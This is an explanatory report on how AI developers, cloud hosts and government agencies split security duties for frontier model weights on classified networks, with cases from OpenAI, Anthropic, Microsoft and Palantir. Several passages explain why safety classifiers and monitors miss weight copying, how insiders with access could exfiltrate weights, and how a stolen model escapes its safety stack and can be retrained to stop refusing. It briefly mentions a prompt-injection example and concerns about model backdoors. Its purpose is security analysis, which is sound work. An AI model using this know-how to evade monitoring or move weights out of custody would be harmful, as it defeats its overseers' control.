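# Dividing security duties among AI developer, cloud host and government customer for hosted frontier model weights

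## What is being protected, and by whom

Governments now run some of the most capable AI models on their own networks, including classified ones. The company that trained such a model often does not own the machines it runs on, and the agency using the model does not own the model. Several organizations therefore have to divide security work that one firm would otherwise do itself, such as holding the encryption keys, watching the logs, and detecting a leaked copy and telling the others. How to divide this work is in dispute, partly because model weights differ from most of what cloud providers protect.

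### Weights, and why a leak is permanent

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and the final numbers are its weights. RAND, an American research institute, describes weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. It counts a model as "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

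Weights cost far more to make than to use. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which RAND thinks the thief might work out from the weights.

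Unlike the theft of a password, the theft of model weights cannot be undone, because canceling a key does nothing to a file that someone has already decrypted and copied. The thief also escapes the safety classifiers and monitors that the developer runs around the model, and so can use it without restriction. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. None of this applies to a model whose developer has published the weights, since guarding any particular copy is then pointless.

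Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the model runs on decrypted weights. To answer a question, accelerators (the specialized chips that run the model) multiply the input by the weights, layer after layer. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size. The weights therefore stay decrypted in the accelerators' memory for as long as the model is in service.

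The best available design reduces the weights' exposure but does not eliminate it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the weights arrive encrypted and that only the accelerator decrypt them, so the surrounding computer never has access to the unencrypted weights. They are still unencrypted in the accelerator's memory during computation, so the draft also calls for tamper protection around that memory. Current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in a neighboring processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The weights' security therefore depends in part on anyone with physical access to the running machine, regardless of the contract's terms.

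Frontier models are easier to defend because they take up terabytes. RAND suggests capping how much data can leave the machines that hold them, for example by giving each researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need more than eighty years to copy out a one-terabyte model. RAND advises planning for an effective size at least ten times smaller, because a thief could settle for lower-precision weights or part of the model. A tenfold reduction would shorten the theft to about eight years.

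### Three parties and three arrangements

The developer is the company that trained the model and owns the weights. The host operates the machines the weights run on. It may be a cloud provider or an integrator that assembles systems for the government. The customer is the government body that uses the model. Sometimes one company is both developer and host, so the only boundary is between that company and the customer.

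Frontier models reach government users in roughly three ways. One is through a government cloud region, which the cloud provider reserves for government work and runs separately from its commercial service. The region still connects to outside networks, so the developer can in principle monitor and update its model from its own offices if the other parties agree.

An air-gapped classified region is also part of the provider's cloud, but it has no connection to the public internet, so neither a remote thief nor the developer has a direct route in. New weights and software patches have to go in by a controlled transfer, and logs come out the same way, if at all.

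The customer can also put the hardware in its own building. RAND calls this "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organization runs the model independently, and lists it as one of five environments where weights need protection. The customer then decides who enters the room and may also hold the administrator accounts, while the host's role may be limited to installation and repairs.

In each case the government has to approve the system before it operates. An officer called the authorizing official accepts the system's risk and gives that permission. For cloud services, much of the evidence comes from standing programs. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives federal agencies a common method of assessing, authorizing and monitoring cloud products, and FedRAMP High is its strictest baseline for unclassified data. The defense department sorts cloud services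 into impact levels by the sensitivity of the information they hold, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information classified up to Secret. All these categories are based on the government's information and don't account for the value of the developer's weights, which may be worth far more to a foreign intelligence service than the documents an agency feeds into the model.

### The shared-responsibility model

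Cloud companies already have a standard way of dividing security work with their customers, called the shared-responsibility model. When an agency rents a virtual server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for everything from the physical security of the building up to the host operating system and the virtualization layer, the software that divides one machine among several tenants. The agency is responsible for the operating system inside its rented server, including security patches, and for its own applications and firewall settings. AWS would therefore be at fault if a burglar carried a disk out of the data center, while the agency would be at fault if an intruder got in through a hole it had never patched.

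The division of duties between cloud host and customer depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare server does most of the configuration itself, as AWS explains in its documentation, while one that buys a finished application does very little. MeriTalk reported that Dave Raley of the US Marine Corps' Operation Stormbreaker told a July 2026 conference that tasks such as patching, logging, network monitoring and incident response "have to happen" under every cloud arrangement, whether the agency does them or pays someone else to.

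The shared responsibility model used in cloud computing works well for its original purpose, protecting a customer's data on a provider's machines. The customer owns the data and suffers if it leaks, so it has a strong reason to do its share. Model weights on a government network, however, belong to the AI developer, while both the host and the customer may have custody of them.

Existing schemes for dividing cloud security duties are hard to apply to model weights because the party responsible for the weights changes with the contract. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI hardware, makes the software and data that a client brings "the sole responsibility of the Client" (*What is a Shared Responsibility Model?*). If the developer rents the machines and sells the agency access to the model, the weights are the developer's own data and this rule fits reasonably well, though it does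 little to define the agency's duties. If the agency rents the machines and loads a licensed model onto them, the weights become the agency's sole responsibility, even though the developer bears much of the loss from a leak. If the host sells the model as a finished service, the host is responsible for the weights, and the developer is not a party to the agreement between host and agency.

The most developed attempt to extend the scheme to AI comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the founders, so its members include both developers and hosts. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The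 model-provider layer is new and covers the developer separately. CoSAI's main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

CoSAI illustrates the rule with an attack in which someone feeds a chatbot hidden instructions and gets it to expose personal data from a connected database. The developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such instructions, the platform provider for keeping tenants apart, the application's builder for the guardrails, and the organization that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. In this example, too, the leaked data is the customer's.

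None of CoSAI's responsibility tables has a row for custody of weights. The duties it gives model providers cover how they design, test and document a model, disclose its vulnerabilities, and sign it cryptographically, which proves that nobody has altered it but does not prevent copying. CoSAI mentions model theft once, in a sample prompt that leaves users to work out for themselves who owns the risk.

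Nearby entries in CoSAI's framework assign responsibility differently. For platforms, CoSAI makes the developer accountable for "Model Safety & Security Systems" and the cloud provider accountable for the computing infrastructure. When an organization rents bare infrastructure and brings its own model, CoSAI gives that organization complete responsibility for the model's safety and security. Yet for that same case, the summary table marks the model-provider layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", which is hard to reconcile with a single accountable party. After a leak, a developer, a host and an agency could each find grounds in the framework for blaming another. In any case, CoSAI leaves liability to contracts and regulation.

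### RAND's security levels

RAND addresses how much protection weights need, rather than CoSAI's question of who is responsible. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, have become the common vocabulary for the subject. RAND drew on interviews with about thirty experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights to define them. Each level is defined by the attacker it should withstand and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

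| Level | Attacker it should likely stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption; access logs; ordinary cloud data centers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A dedicated cloud network such as AWS GovCloud; machines not shared with other organizations; at most 20 people able to copy the weights |
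| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; controls equivalent to FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information; eight independent layers of defense |

Confidential computing, which appears at SL4, means running software in a hardware-protected area that the machine's administrator is not meant to be able to read. Experts agreed that it was important, although in mid-2024 RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production. They disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

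FedRAMP High is only one of many items the table lists for SL4, so a host that meets it has not necessarily reached SL4. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not provide the isolation SL4 demands, and it ruled out any cloud arrangement without at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. A classified region may come closer, but it separates government work from other work rather than isolating one company's weights.

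A more basic mismatch with government hosting is that RAND wrote its benchmarks for AI companies to apply to themselves. At SL3 no third-party service may have access to the weights, and at SL4 the company should never give any third party access. To the developer, the host and the customer are both third parties. Hosting can comply with these rules only if the host cannot read the contents of the machines it runs, and in 2024 the technology for that was immature. RAND left "better defining the roles of different actors" to later work.

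Later work has mostly addressed other questions. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues, who lead a nonprofit task force of engineers and security specialists, published a draft standard in March 2026 that aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They propose an air-gapped network containing "weight enclaves", each housed in a single facility and subject to a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth. The network is meant for a developer's own research, training and internal use. The company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building, and internal vetting replaces government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues promise a later mapping from IL6 and FedRAMP High to SL5, which would be more directly useful to a government host.

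An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls for a national sprint toward SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applied the five-level method to the know-how behind AI models and found 44 routes of attack on it. Know-how spreads through documents and conversations, whereas weights, as RAND notes, can be centralized and secured. Hosting weights on government networks weakens that advantage, because each new site puts another copy in someone else's custody.

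### The duties and the four positions

Someone must hold the keys that decrypt the weights, and someone must have physical custody of the machines. Someone must also patch the software and replace the model as newer versions appear. When there are signs of a leak, someone needs the logs and the authority to investigate, and must then notify the others. How these duties are divided also affects how much a developer may disclose about an incident on a classified network and who pays for the damage.

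Advocates of developer control would leave the keys and the monitoring with the company that made the weights, wherever the weights run. Advocates of customer control hold that a government must control whatever its operations depend on, and that a supplier should not be able to switch it off or observe its use. Others would give most of the security duties to the host, whose controls government assessors have already examined and the other parties can rely on. A fourth proposal is joint custody, based on how governments handle their own cryptographic keys, in which no party could release or copy the weights alone.

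## Frontier models on classified networks, 2024 to 2026

Frontier models first reached classified American networks in 2024. In both early cases, the developer supplied the model and a company that already ran systems for the government hosted it. A national laboratory began running a model on its own supercomputer in 2025, and the defense department signed agreements with eight companies in 2026. Most of what is known comes from announcements by the companies and agencies, except for the arrangements for Anthropic's Claude, which came out in a lawsuit.

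### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's classified clouds

In May 2024 Microsoft deployed a model based on GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies. Microsoft hosted the model, which OpenAI developed. William Chappell, a Microsoft chief technology officer, said the model ran in an air-gapped cloud environment, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024).

In January 2025, Microsoft announced in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) that its Azure OpenAI service could now operate in its Top Secret cloud under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which governs how intelligence agencies authorize systems. The available models included GPT-4o. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) approved the service for IL6 in early February. Phillips (2025) wrote in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that these approvals, together with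 existing ones for unclassified work, allowed the service to handle US government data at every classification level. He named Palantir, which builds data platforms for the military and intelligence agencies, as an early adopter in both the Secret and Top Secret clouds.

Microsoft promised that the customer's prompts and outputs would stay inside the Top Secret cloud and would be "not available to OpenAI". A developer without access to this data can't watch for misuse by reading what users type. Microsoft made no similar public promise about OpenAI's weights. It did not say in either announcement who holds the keys that decrypt them, whether its own administrators can read them, or who brings new versions into the cloud. The two companies may well have settled these questions in a contract.

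### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

Claude reached classified networks through Palantir and AWS. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude 3 and 3.5 had become available that month in Palantir's AI Platform. Palantir hosted the models in its own IL6 environment on AWS's cloud, where they ran through Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for building and running machine-learning models. DISA had accredited both Palantir and AWS at IL6.

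The job of hosting was therefore split, and the companies did not say how. SageMaker is a managed service, which suggests that AWS probably patched at least some of the software beneath the model. Either company, or both, could have held the keys or had administrator access to the machines.

Since March 2025 the defense department has also used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Far more is public about this arrangement because Anthropic sued the department in 2026, after the department labeled it a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the most detailed public account of who does what in any of these deployments.

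According to the court, Anthropic's only part in deployment is to provide the model to the department or a prime contractor. After that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The company's usage policy for the department is purely contractual, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

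The court also described how a new version goes into service. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the department then run security tests and compare the new model's answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this evaluation and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

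Much of this account rests on evidence from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it had no access. But the department had argued that Anthropic could disable or change the model during a military operation, so it had a strong reason to produce evidence of a back door if it knew of one. Instead, it backed away from the claim. The account is therefore fairly strong evidence about Claude, though other developers may have negotiated different terms.

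It is less clear how much the military used OpenAI's models on classified networks before 2026. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, summarizing a February 2026 Reuters report, described Claude as the only one of the chatbots under negotiation that was already on those networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Both statements are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's approvals. The Pentagon may have made little use of the Microsoft service even though it was authorized, or Reuters may have counted only defense networks, while Microsoft's first customers were intelligence agencies.

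### OpenAI's model on a laboratory supercomputer

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, chose a third arrangement, running a model on its own computer. In January 2025 OpenAI said that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models, "o1 or another o-series model", on Venado, the laboratory's Nvidia-based supercomputer. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, would share the machine.

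Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement the same month included a plan to move Venado to a classified network, which took place later that year. By August 28, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that oversees the three laboratories, confirmed the deployment the same day but referred only to "o-series reasoning models" (NNSA, 2025).

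Venado is the clearest example of on-premises deployment in this group, since the weights of a commercial model are stored on the laboratory's own machine. Microsoft's role is less clear, because OpenAI's phrase about working with Microsoft could mean that Microsoft only helped with installation, or that it administers the software or holds the keys.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the defense department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The department said in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that all eight companies would provide resources to deploy their technology on both IL6 and IL7 networks. IL7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their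 AI* (2026).

A company could have an agreement before its model was running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract while others were still finalizing the details. The department did not say when it would deploy the models or what it was paying. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was also unclear how the department would use the tools. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had still told Congress and the public little about their use.

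The eight companies have different roles. Michael described them as a mixture of open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. OpenAI is a developer, as is SpaceX since it absorbed xAI, the maker of Grok. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, and its Gemini was among the first models on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. Oracle operates ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, some of them cleared for Top Secret and special access programs, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026). Oracle's own statement (2026) refers to deploying "Oracle's advanced AI capabilities", which does not specify whose models it will host.

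The department did not say which host would run which developer's model. OpenAI's models could stay in Microsoft's cloud or also run on AWS or Oracle machines. The department says it is building its systems to avoid dependence on one vendor. If each model can run on several hosts, that policy also creates more copies of the weights to guard.

Some of the newer models were in use within a few months. In September, Michael said that people working in Maven, the military's main platform for organizing intelligence, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. Palantir operates Maven, so by then at least two developers had models on another company's platform.

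### The removal of Claude

Anthropic was not on the May list. It had refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would stop using Anthropic's products within six months. On March 5, the department's chief information officer told every component to remove them from all systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1.

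The department missed that date. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said all work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September. He gave no basis for the percentage, which could refer to users, contracts or software systems.

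On October 5 the department announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". An official gave the statement to the BBC, whose report appears on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A spokesperson gave the same statement to the trade publication MeriTalk, which reported it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

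The BBC's sources contradict part of Michael's account. Several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude the week before, for intelligence gathering and in military operations against Iran, and multiple sources said Claude was built into Maven. If some of that late use was on Maven, not all of the work there had moved months earlier. Most of the sources were anonymous, but there were several, including former defense officials and contractors, and Michael had an interest in making the change look easy. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

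Some use may continue. On November 20 a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". That answer is narrower than the October statement. The quotation comes second-hand from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so some caution is warranted. The most likely exception is Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency, part of the defense department, was reportedly using it in the spring despite the ban.

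The dispute is also still in court. A district court struck down one of the two supply chain designations in August, an appeals court upheld the other in September, and the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

Whether the department and its contractors deleted their copies matters for the security of the weights, but the October statement addresses only use. A copy of Claude Gov left on a server or backup disk is as useful to a thief as one in daily service, and fewer people may be monitoring it. Anthropic cannot access these systems to check, so it would have to rely on assurances from the department and the companies that hosted the model.

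### The deployments compared

The table covers the American deployments described above. The last column gives what the parties or the court have made public about security duties.

| Model | Date | Host or operator | Level | Public information on duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-based model, later GPT-4o | Deployed May 2024; Top Secret authorization announced January 2025 | Microsoft | Top Secret, air-gapped | OpenAI cannot see prompts or outputs |
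| OpenAI models in Microsoft's Secret cloud | Authorized February 2025 | Microsoft | IL6 | No holder of keys or logs named |
| Claude 3 and 3.5 | November 2024 | Palantir, on AWS | IL6 | Palantir hosts with AWS support; division of duties not given |
| Claude Gov | In defense use from March 2025; department reported an end to use in October 2026 | Partner platforms | National security systems | Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores; cloud providers and the department test new models |
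| OpenAI o3 | Running by August 2025 | Los Alamos, on its Venado supercomputer | Classified network | Laboratory has the hardware; OpenAI planned the deployment with Microsoft |
| Models from the May 2026 agreements | Agreements announced May 2026; ChatGPT and Grok in use on Maven by September | Palantir for Maven; other pairings of model and host not given | IL6 and IL7 | No holder of keys or logs named |

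Microsoft, Anthropic, Palantir and the defense department do not say in their announcements who holds the keys to the weights. Microsoft and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California say that the developer cannot read the prompts, but not whether the host or the customer reviews the logs. Only the court, in its description of Claude Gov, says who does any of the work on updates. It covers testing and replacing the model, but not who patches the operating systems and other software on the machines that hold the weights.

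## The case for the developer keeping control

Under developer control, the company that trained a model would keep the keys to its weights, run the monitoring and decide who may handle a copy, even on a classified network that someone else owns.

The first argument for the developer keeping control is that it loses the most if the weights leak. The agency would still have a working model and the host could still rent out its machines, but the developer would permanently lose exclusive use of something very expensive to train. It therefore has the strongest reason to keep paying for security when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The agency and the host also have something at stake, but their losses are less certain. An enemy with a copy of a model that military analysts rely on could study it for weaknesses, and a host that let weights leak might struggle to win its next contract.

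The developer also knows best what ordinary use of the weights looks like. If a program reads the whole weight file at three in the morning, a host's administrator may not know whether the model is restarting or someone is copying it. The developer runs similar models commercially and knows how often such reads should happen. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its safety policy, describes controls it planned in 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, with a stated reason and an employee's approval. Automated searches of the logs would flag access, and decoy weights would help catch intruders. On a classified network, the developer can use its knowledge only if it, or someone it trusts, can see the logs.

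The defense department's contracts go further, crediting AI companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this dubious. But she was disputing the companies' skill at foreseeing the dangers of their products. A developer could be poor at that and still recognize unusual access to its own files.

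Regulators also hold the developer responsible for its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and names OpenAI subsidiaries as responsible for compliance. Because the developer is accountable for the model, it has a fair claim to control the means of protecting it.

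### OpenAI's agreement with the defense department

The fullest public attempt by a developer to keep a role on classified networks is the agreement OpenAI reached on February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic. OpenAI described it the next day, and added terms on March 2, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says three things are ruled out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce these limits, OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment, a safety stack (the classifiers and other safeguards around the model) that it runs and updates itself, and cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop".

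OpenAI presents cloud-only deployment as a barrier to autonomous weapons, which it says would need a model running on the device. The restriction also helps protect the weights, since a data center is easier to guard than a vehicle an enemy could capture. But the cloud belongs to another company, so OpenAI would need the host to agree on which sites and backups may hold copies, and to let someone check. OpenAI has not named the host. When it signed the deal, it was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Microsoft, however, had been authorized for about a year to offer OpenAI's models in Secret and Top Secret clouds.

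Running the safety stack is harder. Prompts can't leave an air-gapped network, so the classifiers have to run inside it, near the main model. When OpenAI discovers a new way to trick its models, someone has to carry the updated classifier into the network by controlled transfer, probably after the host and the department have tested it. Alerts have to reach a person with a clearance and a recognized need to see the prompts. If that person works for OpenAI, the company runs the stack, but if the alerts go only to the department, OpenAI has just supplied software that somebody else runs. Palantir probably has a part too, since military users were reaching ChatGPT through Maven by September.

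OpenAI also promises cleared "forward-deployed" engineers, who work alongside the customer, and cleared safety researchers. It doesn't say what they can see, whether they can stop anything or how many there will be. Staffing a single monitoring post around the clock takes at least five people on forty-hour weeks. The government grants these employees' clearances and can withdraw them, so the department has a say in who checks on it. Cleared employees can't pass classified details to uncleared managers, even if those managers have to decide whether to end the contract.

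### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Much of the criticism was about surveillance. OpenAI's March additions bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers, and exclude military intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they sign a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new wording was an improvement if the department applied it in good faith. But he also said a hostile lawyer could get around it, because intelligence agencies use "surveillance" as a technical term for intercepting communications, so analyzing purchased location data might not count.

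Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asked what would stop an excluded intelligence agency from having another part of the department run queries for it. OpenAI's published terms contain no answer. The safety stack might not help, because the prompt a classifier checks does not necessarily show who wanted the result.

Carson's comments appear in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a post by an AI blogger who argued that the deal rested mainly on trust. He rejected OpenAI's claim to stronger safeguards than Anthropic's, saying Anthropic already had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. The federal court's later account of Claude Gov, in which Anthropic cannot see prompts and its monitor cannot block them, contradicts him on both points. The court's account deserves more weight because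 the court had evidence from both sides, while thezvi relied partly on private sources. OpenAI's terms may therefore be stronger than Anthropic's were, at least on paper. But the episode is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's safety stack, because an attentive observer had greatly overestimated what Anthropic's engineers could see.

Critics also doubted that the department would have to respect a refusal by the model. If a contract permits all lawful uses, the department could argue that a safety stack may not block a lawful request. OpenAI replies that it retains "full control over the safety stack" and will not deploy without guardrails. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a contract document released under freedom-of-information law contains a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that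 wording and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even on OpenAI's account, the department asked for a model that seldom refuses, so it may well object if OpenAI makes the safety stack stricter.

### Control over use is not custody

All these terms concern what the department may do with the model. In its published account, OpenAI doesn't mention weights, encryption keys or leaks. It doesn't say who may copy the model, who reads the access logs or what happens to the copies when the contract ends. The full contract may cover these points, but nobody can tell from the published clauses.

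The safety stack can't stop someone from copying the weights, because it examines only prompts and answers. An administrator who copies the weight file from storage never sends the model a prompt, so the classifiers have nothing to examine. They might catch someone collecting huge numbers of answers to build an imitation of the model, but that person would not obtain the weights.

Two of OpenAI's terms affect custody indirectly. Cloud-only deployment limits where copies can be. OpenAI also says it is not providing "guardrails off" models, so a stolen copy would still have been trained to refuse some requests. That would only slow a capable thief, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

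### Whether security commitments follow the weights

Developers have also published general security commitments, and an advocate of developer control can argue that these apply to a model wherever it runs. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its older safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In the April 2025 version, the company says it "will require the following practices for High capability models", meaning models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The practices include data-center security, encryption, tight access limits and log monitoring by "24x7 on-call staff". OpenAI makes no exception for copies on other companies' machines.

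OpenAI doesn't explain how it would carry out these practices there, either. The list covers vetting suppliers and having outside auditors check OpenAI's controls, but it doesn't cover companies that hold copies of OpenAI's models. The login rules are for "employees". Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI promises a new assessment if a significant change in a model's "deployment conditions" makes the existing safety reports inapplicable. Moving a model onto a network with no outside connection could qualify, but OpenAI's account of the February agreement doesn't mention a new assessment.

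The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* helps the developer's case less. OpenAI lists model weights in general among its critical assets, but it puts the specific measures under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights". It promises encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as multi-party approval, as well as access controls and inspections for the "hosting infrastructure". OpenAI doesn't define "unreleased". If it means that OpenAI hasn't published the weights, the promise covers a copy in a classified cloud. If it means that OpenAI hasn't yet launched the model, the promise doesn't cover a version in daily use at the Pentagon. OpenAI also doesn't mention copies held by a host or customer.

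Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for model copies hosted by other companies. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, set a security standard called ASL-3 for its more dangerous models. The company had to document how a model would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". In the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka doubted that Anthropic could meet the standard at its cloud hosts. The standard was supposed to protect weights from corporate espionage teams, and a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team physical access to the machines running Claude.

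A respondent from Anthropic wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere and that "cloud environments are no different". Another replied that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because version 2.2 of the policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Habryka objected that "insiders" naturally means Anthropic's own staff, and that reading the term more broadly would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. The second respondent had been thinking only of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and doubted that partners had thousands of such people.

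This dispute about commercial clouds matters more on a government network, because the administrators of a classified cloud are among the people best placed to copy the weights. As Anthropic interprets its standard, it did not promise to stop the people with the most access.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May, so the old clause doesn't establish what the company promises now. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and promises to publish reports on the risks of its models, with redactions that can cover "organizations with whom we work". An outsider may therefore never learn how Anthropic applies the policy to a particular host.

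These commitments bind only the developer, so they will have no effect on a classified network unless the developer writes the same duties into its contracts with the host and the customer.

### What a developer can verify

A developer can verify the most about security before it delivers the weights. It can inspect the host's design, hire testers to attack the system and withhold the weights until the host fixes what they find. After delivery, it depends on what others choose to show it. The customer can export logs after removing classified material, and hardware can release a decryption key only to a machine that proves what software it is running. Neither measure would necessarily reveal that a technician had tampered with a chip a month after delivery. If OpenAI hears of no unauthorized access for six months, that could mean the network is secure or that its operators haven't looked.

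A few cleared employees on site would improve on this, because they could notice an unexplained backup or a new administrator account and ask about it. But OpenAI would have control only if they could also prevent such things, for instance if nobody could load or copy the weights without an OpenAI employee taking part. OpenAI doesn't claim to have that power.

OpenAI says it "could terminate" the contract if the government breaks the terms. Termination would end the department's right to use the model, but copies would remain on the host's machines until someone deleted them. The department took more than seven months to stop using Claude and did not mention deletion in its final statement.

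The developer has more leverage over the next model, because the department wants newer versions and the developer can withhold one until the host corrects a security fault. This works only while the department has no good alternative, and by May 2026 the department had signed agreements with eight companies, partly to avoid depending on any one of them.

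## The case for the customer controlling what it runs

Under customer control, the government body that runs a model decides what it may do, when it changes and when it stops, and the supplier cannot monitor, alter or disable it. The defense department made the fullest public argument for this arrangement in litigation in 2026, while defending its decision to exclude Anthropic.

### The department's argument

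A commander who plans an operation around software needs to know that it will behave the same way during the operation. If the supplier can change the software or switch it off remotely, the plan depends on the supplier's continued consent. If the supplier can read the prompts, it can learn what the military is preparing. Even a loyal supplier poses these risks, because its executives might sincerely object to an operation, or an enemy might break into the company and use the same remote connection.

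Hegseth treated the matter as a question of authority. In January 2026 he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told Anthropic at a meeting on February 24 that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

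Emil Michael set out the technical argument in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He considered the company's contract terms a danger too, because they gave it an "operational veto". Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

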